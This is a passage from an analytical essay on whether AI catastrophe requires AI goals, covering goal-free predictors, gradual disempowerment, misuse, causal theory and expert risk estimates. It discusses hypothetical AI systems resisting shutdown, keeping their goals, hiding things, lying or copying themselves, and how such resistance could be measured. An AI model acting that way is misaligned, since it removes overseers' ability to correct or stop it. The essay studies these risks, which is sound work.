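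This loop can happen even if training never rewards the predictor for influencing anyone, as long as people act on the forecast and the next set of data includes the results. LawZero's method of looking for a consistent forecast could avoid this particular mistake, because 50 is the only consistent forecast here. But in a town with two consistent forecasts, whoever wrote the rule for choosing between them could decide the town's future without knowing it.

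As more institutions act on the forecasts, the residents' plans have less influence on what happens unless the predictor takes them into account. At the extreme, the outcome *y* would always equal the forecast *f*, and people couldn't learn from the forecasts' accuracy whether they could have had a different future. This stage doesn't require an AI that acts either, because the employers and officials act on the forecasts.

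### Can tools replace workers?

All these stages can happen with tools alone, but they don't amount to the full argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry that institutions will no longer need people. A city can use a predictor to find out which water pipe will burst, but it still needs a plumber to mend the pipe, and the plumber earns a wage, pays tax and can go on strike.

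Tools can still replace a lot of the work that consists of judging things. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening in which the AI only had to assess scans. Radiologists with AI support had 44 per cent fewer scans to read than under the standard system, in which two radiologists read each scan. They also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

For a rough idea of the limit, suppose 40 per cent of all pay is for judgement of this kind, tools cut that pay by the same 44 per cent, and nobody finds other work. If pay for work starts at 60 per cent of GDP, it falls to about 49 per cent. These assumptions are invented and probably pessimistic, since people usually do find other work. The change would be painful, but governments and firms would still need most people. In the end state Kulveit and colleagues describe, by contrast, labour's share falls towards zero.

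Getting there would take machines that drive lorries, mend pipes and guard buildings. A company could build some of them, such as a self-driving lorry, by running a predictor in a query loop like the scanner firm's. The predictor would have no goals, but the lorry as a whole would have one in LawZero's sense, because it would favour safe delivery over a crash.

Whether this counts as a catastrophe without AI goals depends on whether the claim is about the predictor or the lorry. The lorry would have a goal only in the slight sense that a chess engine does, and the scenario doesn't require it to seek power or resist being switched off. If a billion such machines left people with no work and no influence, it would be odd to blame the machines' goal of delivering parcels. But strictly, the machines would have goals, so the full version of *Gradual Disempowerment* is not a clear case of catastrophe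 without them.

The advice-only version is cleaner but weaker. People are still needed and can still strike, vote or refuse an order, but they become less able to judge what to demand and whether they have got it. This version gets some support from Sharma and colleagues, who expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. Such teams could outperform people working alone even if the human members mostly followed advice.

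### Could people take control back?

People can stop using a tool that doesn't resist, but giving up a predictor that saved lives every day would be hard, even for a government that worried about depending on it. Zhou's own hospital tried an AI tool for colonoscopy for three months, saw no improvement and stopped using it. That was a much easier choice, because the tool wasn't helping and the doctors could work without it.

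Tools could also be designed to do less damage to people's skills. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that the loss depends on how people use AI, not just on whether they have it, and that better design can help them keep practising. But people may be most tempted by the help that is easiest to use. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for AI help more often when they had to give up less to get it. Those who asked did worse than others once the help was gone, although they may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with.

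A second reply is that people would still own the AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that ownership may not protect anyone during rapid change. England's landed aristocrats owned most of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They lost it to other people, though, so the example doesn't show that humanity as a whole could lose control. Christiano worries about a more relevant case, in which investors own ever more profitable companies but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they are having an effect. An honest predictor wouldn't manipulate them, but they might still be unable to tell whether their instructions made sense.

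Competition might also protect people, because firms have to give customers what they want. This is a good objection to the advice-only version, in which most people still have wages to spend. It is weaker if people want something that is bad for them. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations more positively than usual when they were at risk of false beliefs or were handing over their judgement. A company that chose the better-selling of two versions of a predictor might therefore pick the one that encouraged more dependence. LawZero's rules forbid choosing a version that way, but its competitors might not follow them.

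*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, assume that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption may not hold, because chip factories and power grids need stable governments and skilled staff, and a society that had badly weakened its institutions might struggle to keep improving its AI. Such a breakdown could force people to make decisions again, though they would be out of practice.

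People could also ask a goal-free predictor whether they were losing control, and it would have no reason to lie. Kulveit and colleagues recommend better forecasting tools to strengthen human influence, but they think noticing the problem might not be enough, because each country would be afraid to act alone. That fear would depend on how much growth a country would give up. If a country that went back to human judgement grew by 2 per cent a year while its rivals grew by 3 per cent, its economy would be 18 per cent smaller than theirs after 20 years. Many countries would accept that to keep control of their affairs. If the country grew by 3 per cent while its rivals grew by 8 per cent, its economy would be 61 per cent smaller, and it might not be able to defend itself.

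With tools alone, the loss of control would probably be reversible in most cases. People once learned medicine, law and engineering from books and teachers, and a predictor with no goal of keeping them dependent could help them learn again. A country that had stopped training doctors might need 20 or 30 years to rebuild the profession. The loss would be permanent only if something kept people from starting to rebuild, such as rivals who would overtake any country that slowed down. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect firms and governments to try harder to evade such laws as the cost of compliance rises.

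## Whose goals count, and whether the claim then says anything

A self-driving lorry has a goal in LawZero's sense even if the predictor inside it has none, and the firm that owns the lorry has goals too. So whether catastrophe requires goals depends on whose goals count. The claim could mean at least four things:

1. The AI system itself must have goals.
2. Someone must have a goal of some kind, whether a person or an institution.
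3. Someone must aim at the harm.
4. The AI system must have goals for one kind of catastrophe, in which it resists human control.

The table applies each version to four cases. The first is the misused oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, which an attacker uses to make a weapon. In the second, a false warning leads a government to launch its missiles. In the third, mistaken ratings bring down the financial system, and in the fourth, people lose control of their institutions by following a predictor's advice. The table treats each case as if it ended in catastrophe, although no government has launched on a false alarm and economies recovered from the crash of 2008.

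| What the claim requires | Misused oracle | False nuclear alarm | Financial crash | Gradual disempowerment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system has goals | No | No | No | No, if AI only gives advice | False if any one case can happen |
| Someone has a goal | The attacker | Leaders defending their country | Banks and investors seeking profit | Firms and officials seeking better decisions | True, but also true of harmless cases |
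| Someone aims at the harm | The attacker | Nobody wants the war | Nobody | Nobody | False |
| The AI system has goals, if it resists control | It does not resist | It does not resist | It does not resist | It does not resist | No counterexample here |

### If the AI system itself must have goals

The philosopher J. L. Mackie distinguished causes from necessary conditions in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), using the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. But it was an essential part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient. Mackie called this an inus condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but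 sufficient.

All the ways a result can come about then form a list of such sets. For an AI catastrophe, the list might begin:

- an AI system with goals, great capability and the means to act; or
- a capable predictor, an attacker who uses it and defences too weak to stop the attack; or
- a serious error, many people who rely on it and no independent check.

AI goals are necessary for catastrophic harm only if every set of conditions that produces such harm includes them. One realistic set without them therefore refutes the claim, provided that the harm is severe enough. A financial crash like that of 2008 would refute the claim that recoverable harm requires AI goals, but not the claim that mass death does. The misused oracle, a system that only answers questions, is a better test of the claim about mass death.

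On Mackie's account, the attacker and the predictor can both be causes of the deaths. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* summarises the test in his later book: a cause is something without which, in the circumstances, the effect would not have happened. If the attacker would have failed without the predictor's answers, both meet this test or, in philosophers' terms, both make a difference to the outcome.

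The test is unreliable when there are substitutes. If three companies offer equally good predictors, an attacker who loses access to one can use another. Each company can then truthfully say that withdrawing its own product would have changed nothing, even though withdrawing all three would have prevented the attack.

### If anyone's goals count

The claim becomes much easier to defend if human and institutional goals count. The attacker wanted to kill people, the investors wanted a profit and the health officials wanted to treat patients well. Even a catastrophe that began with an honest mistake would involve people who built the predictor for a reason and asked it a question because they wanted something.

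That is why the claim has so little content. Every set on the list includes a human goal, but every set also includes oxygen and the existence of human beings. The claim excludes asteroid strikes and perhaps a few very strange accidents, which nobody had counted as AI catastrophes.

Mackie's idea of a causal field, the set of cases being compared, explains the problem. The question "What causes influenza?" is incomplete until someone specifies that set. The virus distinguishes people who fall ill from the rest of the population, but if everyone being compared has been exposed to it, the answer has to be something else, such as weaker immunity. Everyone who uses AI has goals, so when the cases are people's uses of AI, having a goal can't distinguish the uses that end in catastrophe from the rest.

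Suppose people use AI in 10,000 ways and three end in catastrophe. All 10,000 involve a human goal, so knowing that a particular use involves one leaves its estimated chance of catastrophe at 3 in 10,000. Suppose also that 100 of the uses have no independent check on the AI's output, and that two of the three catastrophes are among them. Knowing that a use has no such check raises the estimate to 2 in 100, about 67 times the average. A missing check isn't necessary for catastrophe, since one happened despite a check, but it is a much better guide to what people should fix than the presence of a human goal.

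A defender might reply that the claim is worth making because it keeps attention on people. The philosopher Joseph Pitt took a similar view of technology in general. In *Ethical Colonialism* (2004), he argued that the use of an artefact shows its users' values, not the artefact's, so debates about technology should concentrate on the people who make decisions. On this view, a predictor is neutral and the goals that matter morally are all human.

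*Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) examines Pitt's later defence of this position. Pitt defined a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, of a kind that motivates action. Heyndels agrees with another critic that, under this definition, no object can contain a value. He also thinks the definition confuses endorsing something with the thing endorsed, since a value such as fairness is what people endorse, not their act of endorsing it. In Heyndels's view, people make artefacts to do something, and researchers can find out from evidence what an artefact does, including any harm it causes that nobody intended.

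A tool without preferences can change what people do, whether or not objects contain values. A post on IEET describes the philosopher David Morrow's argument that technologies are not always neutral because they change the costs of people's options. For instance, a government with $10 million to spend on checking its citizens' loyalty could investigate 10,000 people at $1,000 a check, but 10 million if a predictor cut the cost to $1. The officials' goals may be the same as before, in which case they help explain why the government investigates people but not why it can now investigate more of them.

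### If someone must aim at the harm

The claim is much stronger if it requires someone to want the harm, because it then implies that people could prevent every AI catastrophe by stopping those with bad intentions, which accidents show is false.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, recounts the 1987 sinking of the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in the English Channel, which killed almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had been sloppy at every level and had terrible safety procedures, but nobody had wanted the ship to sink. A worldwide vaccination programme that relied on a predictor's mistaken safety estimate could kill far more people in the same way. The accident would require only an ordinary aim, such as preventing a disease, and a serious mistake.

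Unlike the crash and the vaccine, the false nuclear alarm is ambiguous. Leaders who launched would intend to kill people in the enemy country, but not to start a war, because they would believe one had already begun.

Two cases from the history of machinery show how similar harms can occur with and without intent. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986) reports that a Chicago factory owner in the 1880s spent about $500,000 on moulding machines to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then the union was gone.

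Researchers at the University of California had no such aim when they developed a mechanical tomato harvester. The machine cut costs by $5 to $7 a ton, but its price of more than $50,000 meant that it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. An estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. Winner knows of nobody who called this a plot. Science, invention and profit reinforced one another, and the results favoured those who were already powerful.

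The harvester is a small-scale precedent for gradual disempowerment, because each decision made sense to whoever made it and nobody chose the total effect. The precedent is imperfect because large growers gained what farm workers and small growers lost. In the worst version of gradual disempowerment, almost everyone loses influence, so people with money and power would have more reason to stop it.

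### If the AI system resists control

The most defensible version of the claim applies only to catastrophes in which an AI system resists human control, because goals could be essential to one kind of catastrophe and irrelevant to another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of outcomes that can involve losing human life, civilisation's capacities or people's ability to direct their future. It adds that misuse, organisational failure and gradual loss of agency may depend on different combinations of mechanisms.

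The familiar argument for this version is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds another common example, keeping one's existing goals. A system without goals has no reason to do either.

However, this version can easily become true by definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency as observable goal-directed behaviour, in which a system consistently steers outcomes toward specific targets despite obstacles. An engineer trying to switch the system off is an obstacle, so any system that consistently kept itself running would count as goal-directed, whatever was happening inside it.

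The behavioural test that Bengio and colleagues proposed could have the same effect. It treats a reliable but otherwise very unlikely outcome as a sign of a goal. If attempts to switch off an inert machine fail one time in ten, the chance of six failures in a row is one in a million, so six in a row would be good evidence of a goal. But if "having a goal" just means passing the test, nobody could find a system that strongly resisted being switched off without having a goal.

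A claim that could turn out to be false needs a definition of resistance that doesn't mention goals. One way to define it is to compare the system being tested with an inert one that does nothing when people try to stop it. If engineers try to shut down each system 100 times, and fail 5 times with the inert system and 60 times with the system being tested, the tested system's resistance is 55 percentage points. The engineers can measure this without knowing what either system prefers, and then check whether systems without goals ever score highly.

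Some systems with no goals of their own might still defeat attempts to remove them. Suppose a health service plans to stop using its predictor and first uses it to forecast the effects. It correctly forecasts that 2,000 more patients would die in the next year, so the minister cancels the plan. An inert system would have produced no forecast, and the minister might have gone ahead. The forecast stopped the removal, although the predictor had no preference about staying in use.

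Defenders of the claim could refine the definition by leaving out failures that result from an honest and accurate answer. That would make the claim more plausible, because the systems that still scored highly would mostly be those that hid things, lied or copied themselves. It would also make the claim narrower, because the most likely reason for people to keep a goal-free system is that it is useful, and the refined definition would not count that as resistance.

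*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) appears to reject even the narrow claim, but the disagreement is mostly about the word "intentional". The paper says that a sudden loss of control does not require an AI to act intentionally, only to be competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe. A system that carries out a long plan favours the outcomes the plan needs, which is a goal in LawZero's sense even if the system intends no harm.

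### Are the operator and the AI one agent?

One can also defend the claim that the AI system must have goals by considering the misused oracle together with its user. On this view, the two together have intelligence, the means to act and a goal, so the catastrophe still comes from something that combines all three.

List, who developed much of the theory of group agency with Philip Pettit, holds that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. Firms, courts and states can meet these conditions. People who happen to be walking down the same street can't, and even workers who strike together remain separate agents. The main reason to treat firms and states as real agents is that social scientists can't otherwise explain their behaviour well.

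A group can act on a judgement that none of its members shares. Suppose the three directors of a chemical company agree to open a plant only if demand is high, costs are low and the site is safe. Each director doubts a different condition, so every condition gets two votes out of three. If the board votes on each condition separately, it will open the plant, although all three directors think it should not open.

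The scanner firm that used a predictor to gain power over its regulator fits List's conditions well. The predictor's probabilities serve as beliefs, a line of code states the goal, and employees act. The defence is right that this combination is an agent. It is less clear whether the predictor is a member of the group or only its equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a workshop announcement from the Institute for Ethics in AI, includes the question of whether AI systems could be members of group agents.

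List also suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence, running on people instead of electronics. Taken literally, this would make every firm with a goal an AI system with a goal. The claim that catastrophe requires an AI system with goals would then be true whenever a firm was responsible for the catastrophe, and would be nearly as uninformative as the claim that someone must have a goal.

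The defence fails for the financial crash. Lenders, rating agencies and investors did not form a single agent, and economists can explain the crash without treating them as one. Each bank was an agent, but if the claim requires only that some agent be involved somewhere, it is trivial again. The same problem arises with gradual disempowerment, in which a whole society drifts into a state that none of its institutions chose.

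Those who distinguish the operator's goals from the AI's point to three practical differences. People already have laws, police and access controls to prevent misuse, while keeping goals from forming inside a neural network is an unsolved technical problem. Operators are also easier to detect than AI agents, and each operator can direct only a limited number of systems.

These differences are good reasons for different policies, but they are all matters of degree. Someone who runs a downloaded predictor at home leaves little for the police to find, and a government that misuses one may control the police. When a scaffold chooses actions automatically, the operator's attention limits the system much less.

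Systems with and without goals of their own differ more clearly when the operator is gone. If police arrest 90 of 100 people who are using copies of a predictor to plan attacks, 90 copies receive no more questions and do nothing. If each of those people had instead started an AI agent with its own harmful goal, arresting 90 of them might leave all 100 agents at work. List draws a related contrast between group agents, which have people as parts, and AI agents, which people usually only design and put into operation and which may then need little or no human input.

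There is a real difference between a goal that the system has and one that only its operator has. A query loop has a goal, as an agent does, because its program stores the aim and can keep acting on it after its owner is arrested. But this difference doesn't support the claim that an AI system must have goals to cause a catastrophe. If an attacker has already released a plague, it will kill just as many people whether the system had the goal or only the attacker did.

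### Does removing goals lower the risk?

A counterexample doesn't refute the more cautious claim by Fornasiere and colleagues that removing goals reduces risk. In Mackie's terms, if the AI has no goals, any set of conditions that includes them can't be met, but the other sets still can be. How much the total risk falls depends on how likely those other sets are, and on whether removing the goals makes any of them more likely.

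Some invented figures show why the second point matters. Suppose that over some period, very capable agents carry a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe through loss of control, 3 per cent through misuse, 1 per cent through error and 1 per cent through dependence. Ignoring overlaps, the total is 10 per cent. Equally capable predictors might cut the risk from loss of control to 0.5 per cent, for a total of 5.5 per cent. But if companies thought the predictors were safe enough to release to everyone, and this tripled the risk from misuse to 9 per cent, the total would be 11.5 per cent, which is higher than for the agents even though each system would be safer.

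The result also depends on what the predictors replace. If companies used them alongside agents, the 5 per cent risk from the agents would remain, though it might fall if the predictors served as guardrails for those agents.

The best available survey of expert opinion suggests that a lot of risk would remain. Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts rated only the kinds they knew about, saw one another's anonymous reasoning and could revise their answers over three rounds. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

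The experts estimated that if governments and companies carried on as before, there was a 21 per cent chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks, 18 per cent from the concentration of power, and about 17 per cent from misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with people's. With practical, affordable precautions, the estimates fell to 12, 11 and 9 per cent. On these numbers, a design that eliminated misalignment would still leave larger dangers in place.

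That comparison is rough. The categories overlap, so nobody can subtract one from the total. A separate category, dangerous capabilities, was put at 21.5 per cent and covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures. The estimates are also uncertain, with an interval of 15.1 to 27.5 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. Forecasters in earlier tournaments estimated only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, partly because the tournaments used much stricter thresholds, such as 800 million deaths. Above all, Saeri and colleagues did not ask how the risks would change if AI systems had no goals.

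In theory, removing goals should also help more as AI improves. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses systems that developers reward for outcomes, such as curing cancer, without specifying how to achieve them. It argues that the danger from such systems comes from extraordinary competence, not incompetence, and that avoiding catastrophe requires limiting what they can do. A predictor without goals would avoid this danger, though greater competence would make it more useful to an attacker.

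The same paper argues that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount would avert catastrophe and still produce valuable results. A fair comparison should therefore include a third option, a weaker agent. If a hospital could get most of the benefit from an agent too limited to be dangerous, the case for building a very powerful predictor would be weaker, because the predictor would still bring the risks of misuse and dependence.

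Good evidence for the comparative claim would start with pairs of systems that match in knowledge and reasoning ability but differ in whether they have goals. Researchers could give each system to similar groups of people under the same access rules. They could then measure how often the system evaded a shutdown, how much it helped people with harmless substitutes for weapons work, how many of its errors got past reviewers, and how well people managed after losing access to it. Testing only for evasion would favour the system without goals, because it would leave out the other dangers.

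Researchers would need about 47,000 trials of each system to tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000, with the usual standards of statistical significance and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to count minor failures and near-misses instead of catastrophes, and assume that catastrophes become more or less common as these do. Even then, a trial with fixed rules of access couldn't show how widely companies would release a system they believed to be safe, and in the invented example that determines whether the total risk rises or falls.
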